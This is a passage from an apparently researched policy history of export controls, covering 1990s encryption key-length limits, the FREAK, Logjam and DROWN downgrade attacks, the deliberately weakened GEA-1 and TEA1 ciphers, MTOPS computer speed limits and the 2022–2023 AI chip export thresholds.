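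These changes lasted after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption within weeks of the attacks, but neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress supported him, and he quietly gave up. On June 6, 2002, Commerce adopted the Wassenaar change. According to the rule in the Federal Register (2002), American companies could for the first time treat products with keys over 64 bits as mass-market goods, which freed them from reporting their sales.

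Several requirements remained, and some still depended on key length:

| Export in June 2002 | What the exporter had to do |
|---|---|
| Any product up to 56 bits, or a mass-market product up to 64 bits | notify the bureau, then ship |
| Mass-market product over 64 bits | submit it for review; ship at once to the European Union and eight other countries, and elsewhere after 30 days |
| Most other products, to private customers | submit them for review, wait 30 days outside those countries, and in some cases report sales |
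| Network infrastructure products, to governments outside those countries | get a licence |
| Publicly available source code | notify the bureau or send it a copy |

Sales to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria stayed under the existing restrictions. Outside the favoured countries, exporters still needed a licence for encryption technology and for products that let customers add their own ciphers. Diffie and Landau consider the settlement a clever compromise because the rules were strictest for products that protect national communication systems, the main target of American eavesdropping.

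### Why the government gave way

Bills in Congress best explain the timing of the September 1999 announcement. Members had been introducing bills to loosen the controls since 1996, but the bills faced a veto threat and none came close to the votes needed for an override. In 1999, the House's SAFE bill passed all five committees with jurisdiction and was on its way to the floor when the White House acted. The Senate Commerce Committee had also approved a bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records no further action on either. The administration gave industry much of what the bills would have, but by changing the regulations itself, it kept the power to adjust the rules later. Vice President Gore was also running for president and wanted support from Silicon Valley, which detested the policy.

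The bills had support largely because companies said they were losing sales, but their figures are hard to trust. Reinhold cites an Economic Strategy Institute estimate that the controls would cost the American economy $37 billion to $96 billion over five years, or $7 billion to $19 billion a year. In 1992, the software industry had forecast that all American sales of encryption software abroad would reach $3 billion to $6 billion a year by 1997, so the institute must have been counting much more than encryption software. The foreign competitors in the 1999 survey were also still small. Data Fellows of Finland had sales of $14.1 million in 1997, and Check Point, the Israeli company that led the world market for firewalls, took in about $44 million in the first quarter of 1999.

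Brokat's growth makes the industry's fear of future losses more believable than its estimates of their size. The policy relied on American companies dominating the computer market, so that limits on their products affected nearly everyone. If the limits drove customers to foreign suppliers, they would gradually destroy that dominance. Foreign availability gave both companies and officials a reason to change the rules, even before foreign products had taken much of the market. George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* says the 1999 findings, presented to Congress on June 10, arguably led to changes in the rules. But the findings came only three months before the announcement, and the pressure to change the rules was already several years old. Foreign rules clearly influenced the later changes, since those of July 2000 and June 2002 followed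 decisions by the European Union and the Wassenaar members.

The courts probably had a narrower effect. Bernstein's victory in May 1999 gave the government a reason to act before a higher court did, and it may explain why the January 2000 rule placed so few restrictions on public source code. But a ruling about source code could not have forced the government to lift the limits on Windows or Netscape's browser.

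By 1999, public demonstrations of brute-force key searches had discredited first 40-bit and then 56-bit keys. These results supported raising the limit but not abolishing it, since nobody could yet search for a 90-bit key, let alone a 128-bit one. Customers had nevertheless come to expect 128 bits, and Diffie and Landau report that technical arguments that such keys were stronger than the systems around them did not persuade customers to accept less.

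Some of the pressure came from within the government. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, but it often lacked the security they needed because its makers also had to sell it abroad. The NSA approved the changes of January and July 2000, even though officials knew the changes would make some foreign traffic unreadable, so Congress probably did not simply overrule the intelligence agencies. The agencies had kept the review of new products and the controls on sales to foreign governments, and a law like SAFE might have left them with less.

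### Whether the limits worked

Critics usually judged the controls by whether people abroad could get strong encryption, and by that test the controls failed. Reinhold called them futile. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar repeated the 1999 survey in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016) and wrote that the original showed the restrictions had done nothing to reduce availability. The 1999 survey could not fully support that claim, because nobody knows how many foreign products there would have been without the controls, but it did show that foreign buyers who wanted strong encryption that year had plenty of choice.

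According to the National Research Council, officials meant the controls to delay the spread and use of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence what companies developed. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would lose some access in the long run. The controls did better by this more modest standard, and even Kaufman counted it as a success for the controls that no encryption was in mass use worldwide in 1996.

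Browsers give a rough idea of the delay. From July 1996, Americans could download Netscape's 128-bit edition for free, but the company could not offer it freely to the rest of the world until the January 2000 rule, so the limits kept strong encryption out of the standard foreign browser for at least three and a half years. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by civil liberties campaigners, still called export controls the most powerful obstacle to the spread of encryption.

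Diffie and Landau also consider the controls "remarkably effective" in reducing the use of encryption inside the United States, and say the policy of preventing widespread encryption succeeded for forty of its fifty years. This record offers little support for key-length limits, because armies and governments bought nearly all encryption equipment during most of the successful decades, and the 40-bit limit was in force only during the ten years of failure.

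Reinhold's paper contains some of the best evidence that the controls had an effect. He calls them futile but also blames them for discouraging companies from building encryption into operating systems and computer chips, and for leaving "every sector of American society" open to spying by insiders. Both claims can be true, as they were for the browser lock. A drug cartel could still download PGP, but most people used whatever encryption came with their software.

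It is uncertain how much of the delay the controls caused, because other things also held encryption back. Diffie and Landau mention that it was hard to build into communication systems and that early buyers gain little until nearly everyone they deal with has it too. Export controls can't be the whole explanation, since in their judgment only a minuscule share of the world's communications was encrypted in August 2000, seven months after the main limits had gone.

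It is also unclear how much the delay helped the police. According to the company Digital Data Security, a 1997 study of organised crime and terrorism by a defence contractor and Dorothy Denning, a prominent supporter of the government's policy, found that criminals sometimes used encryption but that it had rarely prevented a conviction. Denning stopped backing key recovery until someone could show that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The finding could equally mean that export controls were unnecessary or that they had kept strong encryption out of the products most criminals used. Digital Data Security, which wanted to export its own software, took it as proof that they were unnecessary.

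## Export-grade encryption that stayed in use after 2000

After the rule of January 2000, software makers had no legal reason to keep export modes in their products. Many kept them because visitors with old browsers could not have connected to a server without them. By 2015 up-to-date browsers did not need the export modes, but they remained in the protocol's specification, in common encryption libraries and in the settings of millions of servers. Between March 2015 and March 2016, researchers announced three ways to use the export modes to attack people with modern browsers.

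### How a downgrade attack works

Before two programs can communicate securely, they must agree on a mode. The browser sends a list of the modes it supports, and the server picks one. These first messages travel unencrypted because the two sides don't have a key yet. An attacker who can alter the traffic, such as someone running a Wi-Fi network, can therefore carry out a downgrade attack by removing the strong modes from the list and leaving only an export mode. The server then responds as if the browser supported nothing stronger, even though both programs support a stronger mode.

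As a safeguard, the protocol has each side end the negotiation by sending a check on all the messages so far, which should fail if the list was altered. But the check relies on the keys the two sides have just agreed on, so an attacker who can break those keys while the browser is still waiting can also forge the check.

### FREAK, Logjam and DROWN

The FREAK attack, announced on March 3, 2015, exploited the export mode's 512-bit limit on public keys. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, of the French research institute INRIA, discovered the attack with colleagues.

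1. The browser asks for an ordinary strong connection, and the attacker changes the request to ask for the export mode.
2. A server that still supports the mode replies with its temporary 512-bit key.
3. The browser never asked for such a key and should refuse it, but a bug makes it accept.
4. The browser encrypts the session's secret value with the short key, so an attacker who has broken that key can read everything that follows.

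Breaking a 512-bit key took about seven hours and cost as little as $100. Because servers reused their temporary keys, an attacker could do this work in advance.

Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), at the University of Michigan, scanned the internet daily and found that the share of servers with browser-trusted certificates that accepted export keys fell from 36.7 percent on the day of the announcement to 6.5 percent a week later. Among the million most popular domains, the share fell only from 9.6 to 8.5 percent, so most of the quick repair happened outside that group. The makers of most affected browsers, including Safari, Internet Explorer and Chrome for Android, issued patches within days. Server operators could also protect their visitors by disabling export modes.

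Some of the exposed sites belonged to the American government. A copy of the discoverers' report at Vulners, a vulnerability database, lists the NSA's website among those that accepted export keys. Durumeric and colleagues' list still included the sites of the Senate, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the federal jobs service on March 10.

Logjam followed in May, attacking Diffie-Hellman key exchange, in which two sides calculate a shared key from a public prime number and exchanged values. The export mode limited the prime to 512 bits. FREAK needed a browser bug, but Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) traced Logjam to the protocol, so it affected every modern browser. The server signed the prime but not the name of the mode, so the browser couldn't tell that the short prime belonged to an export mode it hadn't requested.

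Most of the work of breaking such a connection depends only on the prime, and many servers used the same one. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes a week of computation on a single 512-bit prime, after which an attacker could quickly break individual connections that used it. Of the servers that supported the export mode, 80 percent used the most common prime. Mail servers were also exposed, including 14.8 percent of those that used encryption to relay mail. Browser makers responded by rejecting short primes, and the researchers advised server operators to remove the export modes and use 2,048-bit primes.

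DROWN, an attack announced in March 2016, could decrypt connections that had never used an export mode. It worked if a server also supported SSL 2.0, a protocol from the mid-1990s, with the same private key. The attacker recorded ordinary modern connections, altered the encrypted secrets from them and sent these to the server in SSL 2.0's 40-bit export mode. Testing each reply against all 2^40 possible keys showed whether the altered secret had the right form, which revealed a little about the original. About 40,000 probes and $440 of rented computing were enough to decrypt one connection in 900. A bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, made many servers vulnerable to a version that needed far less computing. Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2016), which took part in the work, estimated that 26 percent of servers worldwide were open to that version.

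Browser makers could do nothing about DROWN, so server operators had to switch off SSL 2.0 on every machine that used the same key, including forgotten mail servers. By 2019, only an estimated 1.2 percent of servers were still vulnerable.

| Attack | Export-grade part | Exposed among the top million domains | Exposed among sites with browser-trusted certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK, March 2015 | 512-bit RSA public keys | 9.6% | 36.7% |
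| Logjam, May 2015 | 512-bit Diffie-Hellman primes | 8.4% | 3.4% |
| DROWN, March 2016 | 40-bit symmetric keys in SSL 2.0 | 25% | 22% |

These figures count servers that an attacker could have used, and the DROWN researchers had no reason to think anyone had exploited that flaw before they announced it. Export rules were only part of the cause. FREAK also required careless programming, and DROWN depended on operators leaving an obsolete protocol switched on. Logjam can be traced most clearly to the export rules, because software that followed the standard correctly was still vulnerable.

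### GEA-1 in mobile phones

A server operator can remove a weak mode by changing a setting, but phone makers were much slower to remove one from their products. GPRS, the data service of second-generation mobile networks, gave many people their first mobile internet connection in the early 2000s. One of its first ciphers was GEA-1, which experts at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) designed in secret in 1998. Their requirements were a 64-bit key and an algorithm that was "generally exportable".

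In *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*, Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2021) report that GEA-1, which they obtained from an anonymous source, gave only 40 bits of protection. GEA-1 loads the key into three registers, small stores of 31, 32 and 33 bits. The 31-bit and 33-bit registers together should have nearly 2^64 possible starting states, but the way the cipher loads them leaves only 2^40. An attacker can build a table for the 32-bit register once, then check each of the 2^40 states against it. The attack requires 65 bits of the cipher's output, which an attacker can work out from predictable parts of internet traffic just by eavesdropping.

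Beierle and colleagues tried a million random variations of GEA-1's design and found none nearly as weak, which strongly suggests that the designers weakened it on purpose. An ETSI spokesperson then confirmed to a reporter that "we followed export control regulations that limited the strength of GEA-1" (Vice's *Bombshell Report Finds Phone Network Encryption Was Deliberately Weakened*).

It is less clear which regulations required 40 bits. The design document mentions European restrictions without giving a number. A French decree of 1998 allowed ciphers to be used and imported without authorisation if a key search took no more than 2^40 trials, which matches GEA-1 exactly. But the decree separately exempted ordinary mobile phones, leaving only the export of their base stations controlled.

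GEA-1 had the same nominal and effective key lengths as the International Edition of Lotus Notes. Lotus had reserved its shortcut for the American government, but anyone who learned how GEA-1 worked could use the shortcut in that cipher.

ETSI designed a stronger successor, GEA-2, about a year later, when export rules had eased. In 2013 it prohibited GEA-1 in new phones, but Beierle and colleagues still found GEA-1 in all six phones they tested, which dated from 2016 to 2018 and included an iPhone XR and a Samsung Galaxy S9. David Rupprecht, one of the researchers, guessed that removing it had never been a priority for such a large industry (CASA's *Security With an In-Built Vulnerability*).

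By then operators had largely abandoned the cipher. In a survey of 100 operators that Beierle and colleagues cite, none preferred GEA-1, although 38 preferred no encryption. But phones that still supported GEA-1 were open to a kind of downgrade attack. An attacker could record a session protected by a stronger cipher, then use a fake base station to make the phone reuse the same key with GEA-1. Breaking GEA-1 revealed that key, which the attacker could use to decrypt the recorded session.

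The danger to users today is small, according to CASA's *A Backdoor in Mobile Phone Encryption from the 90s Still Exists* (2021), because most data now travels over newer networks and has another layer of encryption. In the early 2000s most traffic lacked this extra layer, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows whether anyone exploited the weakness.

The researchers asked manufacturers to remove GEA-1 through software updates. Since January 2021 the industry's certification scheme has tested whether new phones still support it. ETSI also decided that future phones should drop GEA-2, which the researchers had broken by a more difficult method. A5/2, an older export cipher for voice calls, was weaker still. *Cryptanalysis of GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Leurent, 2022) reports that the best attack on A5/2 takes 2^16 steps and that the cipher was withdrawn in 2007.

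### TEA1 in radios

ETSI was also responsible for TETRA, a 1990s radio standard that police forces, armies, railways and electricity companies use around the world. Its ciphers were secret too. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels extracted them from a Motorola radio for *All cops are broadcasting* (2023). One of them, TEA1, compresses its 80-bit key to 32 bits before encrypting, which divides the number of keys an attacker must try by 2^48, or about 281 trillion. The researchers could find a key in less than a minute on an ordinary laptop.

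In *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, told Zetter why the key's strength was reduced. If the key had had 80 bits of real strength, he said, "it wouldn't be exportable". Government employees were among the experts who designed the cipher, and he said the committee learned of the reduction only when the experts delivered the cipher. Crypto Museum reports that one of the developers also said the reduction was necessary for export approval, and that it was plain to see in the code.

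Murgatroyd also thought 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. That is hard to accept, because trying every 32-bit key would take under an hour and a half at the speed of the borrowed workstations that broke Netscape's 40-bit encryption in 1995. An attacker would first have had to learn the algorithm, so TEA1's protection depended heavily on keeping it secret. American officials apparently knew TEA1 was weak by 2006. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) cites a leaked diplomatic cable about Italian radios for Iran, in which their encryption was described as "less than 40-bits".

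In a joint statement with an industry association, ETSI (2023) rejected the word "backdoor" because export regulations had determined the cipher's strength. Wouter Bokslag, one of the three researchers, replied that as far as he knew, nobody had ever advertised TEA1 as weaker than the other TETRA ciphers, which also use 80-bit keys (Dark Reading's *TETRA Owner Dismiss Backdoor Claims in Vulnerability Research*). His argument is stronger. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* points out that an openly stated 32-bit key would have satisfied the same rules, so export control can explain TEA1's weakness but not why customers had to believe they were getting 80 bits. ETSI says the radio manufacturers knew of the reduced strength.

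ETSI issued three new ciphers in October 2022 and advised TEA1 users to add end-to-end encryption, a second layer between the radios. In November 2023 it announced that it would publish all the TETRA ciphers, old and new (ETSI, 2023). However, *Observations on TETRA Encryption Algorithm TEA-3* (2025) classes TEA7, one of the three replacements, as obviously weakened, like TEA1. The team that exposed TEA1 later also found a problem in the end-to-end encryption of one manufacturer's radio, according to *Encryption made for police and military radios may be easily cracked*.

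### Whether a slower chip could leave a similar cost

The web attacks and GEA-1 support a narrow conclusion about export limits built into a shared standard as a weak mode. Everyone who uses the standard gets the weak mode, including people officials never meant to make less secure, and it stays until manufacturers and operators remove it. American rules still put visitors to American government websites at risk fifteen years after the government relaxed them, and European rules left a weak cipher in Europeans' phones. TEA1 fits less neatly, because TETRA ciphers are still under export control and TEA1 was often a radio's regular cipher rather than a forgotten fallback. But it also disadvantaged some users at home, since European utilities could not get the stronger cipher that ETSI reserved for Europe's police and emergency services.

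A chip slowed down to meet a performance cutoff would not normally have this effect. It produces equally good answers but takes longer. A company with faster chips doesn't have to slow them down to exchange data with a slower one, and an attacker on the network can't turn a fast chip into a slow one. If the government drops the cutoff, the slow chips already sold stay slow, but this disadvantages only their buyers.

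A performance limit on exported chips could do similar lasting harm only if it were also present in products that unrestricted customers use and an outsider could trigger it. Suppose a manufacturer sold the same chip everywhere and used firmware, the chip's built-in software, to keep exported copies below the cutoff. If a bug let an attacker switch on the limit, the attacker could slow down an American data centre, but the owner would lose speed, not secrets, and would probably notice. Harm could also spread without an attacker if engineers capped the speed of a shared standard for connecting chips so that everyone's equipment would be exportable.

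A flawed governance feature could do more damage. Location verification requires a chip or its software to respond to outside queries, and probably to store secret keys that prove the responses are genuine. If a manufacturer put the feature in every chip to avoid making two versions, American owners would have it too. An attacker who found a flaw might learn where chips were, forge their responses or, if the feature could also disable chips, shut down other people's computers. GEA-1 was built into phones' chipsets and remained in phones for years after ETSI prohibited it, which suggests that such a flaw could be slow to disappear, even where a software update could fix it.

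The comparison with export modes is limited because a location feature can comply with the law and still be secure. An export mode had to be weak to be legal, so better engineering could not have made it safe. The security risk from a location feature depends on how well the manufacturer designs it and how long the manufacturer keeps repairing it.

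## The speed limit on exported computers in the same decade

In the 1990s, the United States limited the speed of exported computers as well as the key length of exported encryption. Supercomputers, unlike encryption code, could not be downloaded or printed in a book, but technology still overtook the speed limit and buyers found a way around it, as also happened with the 40-bit limit. Foreign competition helped to end the key-length limits but hardly affected American computer makers in the restricted countries.

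### MTOPS and the four tiers

From August 1991 to April 2006, the Commerce Department rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), using a formula that estimated a machine's peak speed from its design. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) lists officials' requirements for such a rating: it had to be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit and expressed as a single number. Like the later measure for AI chips, MTOPS gave a theoretical maximum. It ignored how quickly the machine could fetch data from memory.

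In January 1996 the US government sorted countries into four tiers by risk, as GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) describes. Computer exports to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Tier 2 covered countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe. Tier 3 covered 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Military buyers in tier 3 faced a lower speed limit than civilian buyers. The government barred almost all computer exports to tier 4 countries, such as Iran and Libya.

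The table gives the speed, in MTOPS, above which an exporter needed a licence. The figures for 2000 and 2001 come from *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of Commerce's annual report on its controls, and the 190,000 figure comes from the White House's *President Changes Export Controls on Computers* (2002).

| Change | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Tier 3, military buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
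| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | no limit | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | no limit | 190,000 | 190,000 |
| April 2006 | no limit | new measure | new measure |

President Clinton also raised the limits in July 1999. For a civilian buyer in China, the limit rose 27-fold in the six years to January 2002, doubling about every 15 months. The general 40-bit limit on keys, by contrast, did not change for six years.

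Even frequent increases in the limit lagged behind improvements in computers. A 1997 law required exporters to notify Commerce before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and it delayed changes to that notification level by 180 days. The increase to 28,000 that Clinton announced in August 2000 therefore took effect only in late February 2001. By then he had announced a level of 85,000, and Congress had shortened the delay. The 85,000 level took effect on March 20, after the 28,000 level had been in force for about three weeks.

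For tier 4, the government left the limit at 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of the Intel 386, a personal-computer processor of the 1980s. Hardly any computer on sale in 2002 was that slow, so the limit amounted to a ban.

### Ordinary processors overtake the limit

The August 2000 limit shows how closely officials had to follow the market. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the fastest mass-market processor that month ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, and the industry expected one of 6,100 MTOPS by the autumn. A computer with four of the new processors would reach about

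4 × 6,100 = 24,400 MTOPS.

Under the limits of January 1996, a computer with one of these processors would have needed a licence for sale to a Chinese military buyer. It would have been only 900 MTOPS below the limit for civilian buyers. The four-processor machine exceeded the civilian limit of 20,000 MTOPS that applied until August 2000. Officials expected eight-processor computers, rated at 26,000 MTOPS, to be widely available in early 2001. They set the new limit just above that, at 28,000 MTOPS, and replaced it less than five months later.

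The Commerce Department said it aimed to set limits just above what risky buyers could already get from non-American sources. In practice, officials also stopped trying to control American products sold in very large numbers. Manufacturers expected to make tens of thousands of the new chips and computers a month, and officials did not think they could control where so many machines went. By January 2002, the White House noted, a single mail-order processor was more than 25 times as fast as a supercomputer from the early 1990s.

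### Linking computers that each fell below the limit

A buyer could also connect ordinary computers into a cluster and divide a calculation among them. By May 1999, clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit that Clinton set for China fifteen months later. Connecting the machines added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost, and the software was widely available. A research centre in India, a tier 3 country, already had a cluster.

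The rules did not count these combinations. A thousand servers linked by a standard network such as Ethernet had the same rating as the fastest one alone. The Bureau's guide rates such clusters this way and says this follows past practice under MTOPS.

Buyers could also upgrade a computer after delivery. An exporter could probably ship a machine without a licence if it had four processor slots but only one processor, and the customer could then buy three more processors that were not export-controlled. In 1998 GAO asked government agencies for evidence that countries of concern had done this illegally, and they provided none. But the agencies had little chance of detecting it. Inspectors could confirm where a computer was but not what it was being used for, and China had refused inspections until June 1998, when it reportedly agreed to them.

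Getting around the speed limit cost far more than unlocking a browser with Fortify, which was free. Someone who wanted to double a cluster's speed had to buy at least twice as many machines and keep them running.

### When a limit has a basis

Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart of Stanford University studied where a speed limit should go in 1995, for the Commerce and Defense departments. Their work suggests a test with two parts. A limit should be above the speed of computers that officials can't control, and below the speed that important military work requires. If *U* is the fastest uncontrollable computer, *L* the limit and *M* the speed the military work needs, then

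*U* < *L* < *M*.

A limit below *U* burdens sellers without stopping anyone, and a limit above *M* lets through the computers it is meant to block. *U* rises as ordinary computers get faster. Once *U* passes *M*, no limit can avoid both problems, so the policy is no longer justified.

According to GAO, the Stanford researchers put *U* at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in 1995 and expected it to reach 7,000 by 1997. They found that many American security programs used computers rated at about 7,000 MTOPS or at 10,000 and above. That left a narrow range for a useful limit, and the government chose 7,000 for civilian buyers in tier 3.

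They judged a computer's controllability by its power, size and entry price, how easily its owner could upgrade it, how many the maker sold, and whether the maker sold directly or through resellers. They also assumed that a model became uncontrollable after about two years on the open market, because owners replaced their machines and the maker lost track of the old ones. Controllability therefore depended partly on how much the government and industry were willing to spend on tracking.

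The military side of the test is harder to reduce to one number. A 1998 follow-up study by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer listed 172 military applications that had run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them on computers between 20,000 and 28,000. Raising the civilian limit from 20,000 to 28,000 therefore freed computers in the range that American programs had used for those 47 applications, though some of the applications might have run more slowly on a less powerful computer.

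By then, clusters had reached 70,000 MTOPS, well above both limits. The 28,000 limit could still be useful for work that ran poorly on clusters, but for all other work up to 70,000 MTOPS, *U* had already passed *M*.

### GAO's objections to the increases

In several reports, GAO criticised the evidence for the increases. In 1998 it found that the Stanford researchers had offered no data to support their claim that computers below 7,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. For example, they suggested that units became hard to track once somewhere between 200 and several thousand had been sold. Officials also couldn't explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS when their main study put the uncontrollable level at twice that.

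The more serious gap concerned how other countries would use the computers. The Stanford researchers had discussed only American uses, because the government had too little information about foreign ones, and the Defense Department did not assess the threat itself. The Energy Department finished a study in June 1998, two and a half years after the change. It concluded that faster computers would help China's nuclear weapons programme more than any other, particularly if a treaty banned testing.

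Commerce replied that GAO was relying on an outdated Cold War idea of foreign availability, and that computers were hard to control because they were available everywhere. GAO had the better evidence on foreign competition. American manufacturers reported losing no sales to foreign rivals in tier 3, according to GAO's *Export Controls*, a summary of its 1998 testimony. Japan and Germany had similar controls, and China's own machines reached only about 2,500 MTOPS by the estimates GAO collected. The computer limit weakened mostly because mass-market parts, many of them American, became widespread.

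The 1997 law required the President to justify each increase in the speed limit with a report on foreign availability, all potential military uses and their effect on national security. GAO found that Clinton's August 2000 report mentioned only 22 of the 172 known military applications and did not disclose that computer clusters had passed the new limit. In 2002, GAO judged the increase to 190,000 "not adequately justified", as IT World Canada's *GAO* reported. The Bush administration had relied on a forecast that machines with 32 Intel Itanium processors would soon be sold in large numbers.

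The Defense Department eventually answered that a complete list of military uses was impractical, because there were too many and computing changed too fast. It added that computers lasted only three to six years. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006) pointed out that a machine too old for the American military could still be useful to another country. The Department's objection to a complete list is reasonable, but it does not excuse the missing threat assessment, because officials could have examined the most dangerous uses without listing them all.

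In 2000 GAO recommended a panel of experts and a study of military countermeasures, rather than a return to lower limits. It also collected twelve alternatives to the existing system. One was to fit each exported computer with a monitoring device that would report to the United States. Officials and industry representatives warned that owners could tamper with the device, that it might put off legitimate customers, and that even remote monitoring could not reveal how a computer was being used.

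### The measure that replaced MTOPS

By 2006 MTOPS had become a poor guide to which computers mattered. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that cheap processors could now do many short calculations at once for sound and video. MTOPS counted these calculations, which overstated a machine's value for scientific work by up to a factor of two. It also understated the value of vector computers, expensive machines that apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers.

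The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only calculations on numbers of at least 64 bits. It multiplies the number of these calculations per second, in trillions, by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), and the limit for tier 3 was 0.75 WT. A vector computer reached that limit at 0.83 trillion calculations per second, and other computers at 2.5 trillion.

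The change did not close the gap for clusters. In the guide's examples, one AMD Opteron processor rates 0.00156 WT:

| Arrangement of the same processors | Rating | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 in a Cray XT3 supercomputer | 1.6 WT | 213% |
| 1,024 in 256 servers linked by Ethernet | 0.00624 WT | 0.8% |

The Cray needed a licence because its processors communicated over a specially designed network. Officials had decided to concentrate on such machines and stop trying to control ordinary clusters. They cited the Chinese clusters already among the world's 500 fastest computers as evidence that computers at the lower speeds were widely available. The new limit also needed raising. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* describes an increase that followed an international agreement in December 2009.

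### James Lewis's case against chip thresholds

James Lewis, a technology policy specialist at CEPA, an American think tank, argues that this history counts against performance limits on AI chips. He says buyers got around the MTOPS limit by combining slower chips, officials had to keep raising it as chips improved, and the controls encouraged China to build its own chip industry. He expects limits today to strengthen China's AI and chip industries too. Lewis repeated the argument in *H200*, published during the debate over selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

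The record of the 1990s supports Lewis's first two points well, but his third is much less certain. China did build a large chip industry, but it had other reasons to want one, and the limit on its civilian buyers rose so quickly that they could import most mass-market computers. Lewis offers no evidence that separates the effect of the controls from these other causes.

One reply to Lewis is that clusters were a poor substitute for supercomputers in some work. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated in 2000 that clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best parallel supercomputers. Some problems can't be divided into parts that run at the same time, and some battlefield uses need answers faster than a cluster can produce them. Clusters also took a lot of labour to run, although GAO notes that this was less of an obstacle in China and India, where skilled labour was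 cheap. Industry experts estimated the market for the specialised machines best suited to indivisible problems at about 300 a year, few enough to track.

Another reply is that controls can buy time even if they eventually fail. The best evidence is COCOM's Cold War embargo. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, conclude that it worked overall, despite extensive smuggling. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites a 1978 estimate by Maurice Mountain, the Pentagon's director of export controls, that the controls contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. Mountain was judging his own programme, and the article gives more weight to the Soviet economy's inability to make good use of the technology it obtained.

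The limits of the 1990s were looser than COCOM's and probably caused less delay. A Chinese civilian buyer who wanted a single 25,000-MTOPS computer in January 1996 had to wait four and a half years, until August 2000, to get one without a licence. That wait mattered only if a cluster couldn't do the work and Commerce would have refused the licence. In fiscal year 1997, Commerce approved 42 licences for high-performance computers and denied six.

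## AI chip export cutoffs from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the Commerce Department again began limiting exports by peak speed, this time for single AI chips instead of whole computers. Nvidia responded to the first limit, and to its revision a year later, with chips for China that fell just below the cutoff. By November 2026 officials were also counting the computing power of whole data centres, wherever they were located.

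### The limits of October 2022 and the A800 and H800

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), set limits of 4,800 for a chip's speed, on the scale that the bureau now calls TPP, and 600 gigabytes a second for its interconnect, the rate at which it exchanges data with chips other than memory. The rule set a presumption of denial for most applications to send chips covered by these limits to China, so in practice it worked as a ban. The ban also covered chips made abroad with certain American software or technology, which was essential because the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's AI chips.

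A chip needed a licence only if it reached both the TPP limit and the interconnect limit, although some summaries present them as alternatives. Nvidia's A100 chip reached both, with a TPP of 4,992 and an interconnect of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. In November 2022 Nvidia introduced the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same TPP but an interconnect of 400 gigabytes a second. The A800 did not need a licence, so reaching the TPP limit alone was not enough to require one.

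The H800 followed in 2023 as the Chinese version of the newer H100. Nvidia kept the H100's TPP of 15,832, more than three times the speed limit, but cut the interconnect from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. It also slowed the chip's 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need but AI training hardly uses.

The interconnect limit made sense because developers split the training of a large model among many chips, which must constantly exchange results and sit idle when the interconnect is slow. But skilled programmers can avoid much of that idle time. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model describes a training run of 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s. The company's engineers scheduled the work so that most of the data moved while the chips were calculating, and they set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15 percent, to manage the traffic. An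 H100 would have needed some of those units for the same job. The limit therefore seems to have slowed DeepSeek's training modestly and required a good deal of engineering.

The Bureau of Industry and Security reached a similar view before DeepSeek published anything about V3. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) acknowledges that some chips below the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the restricted ones.

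### The October 2023 revision and the H20

The revision replaced the interconnect limit with one on performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. It also added a middle tier of chips, which a company could sell to China without a licence if it notified the bureau first and the government raised no objection within 25 days. The bureau thought a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could train large AI systems by using enough of these chips.

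For a data-centre chip going to a civilian buyer in China, the new lines worked as follows.

| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | get a licence, which officials presumed to refuse |
| 1,600 to just under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | get a licence, which officials presumed to refuse |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | notify the bureau and wait |
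| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | notify the bureau and wait |
| anything lower on either scale | | nothing under these lines |

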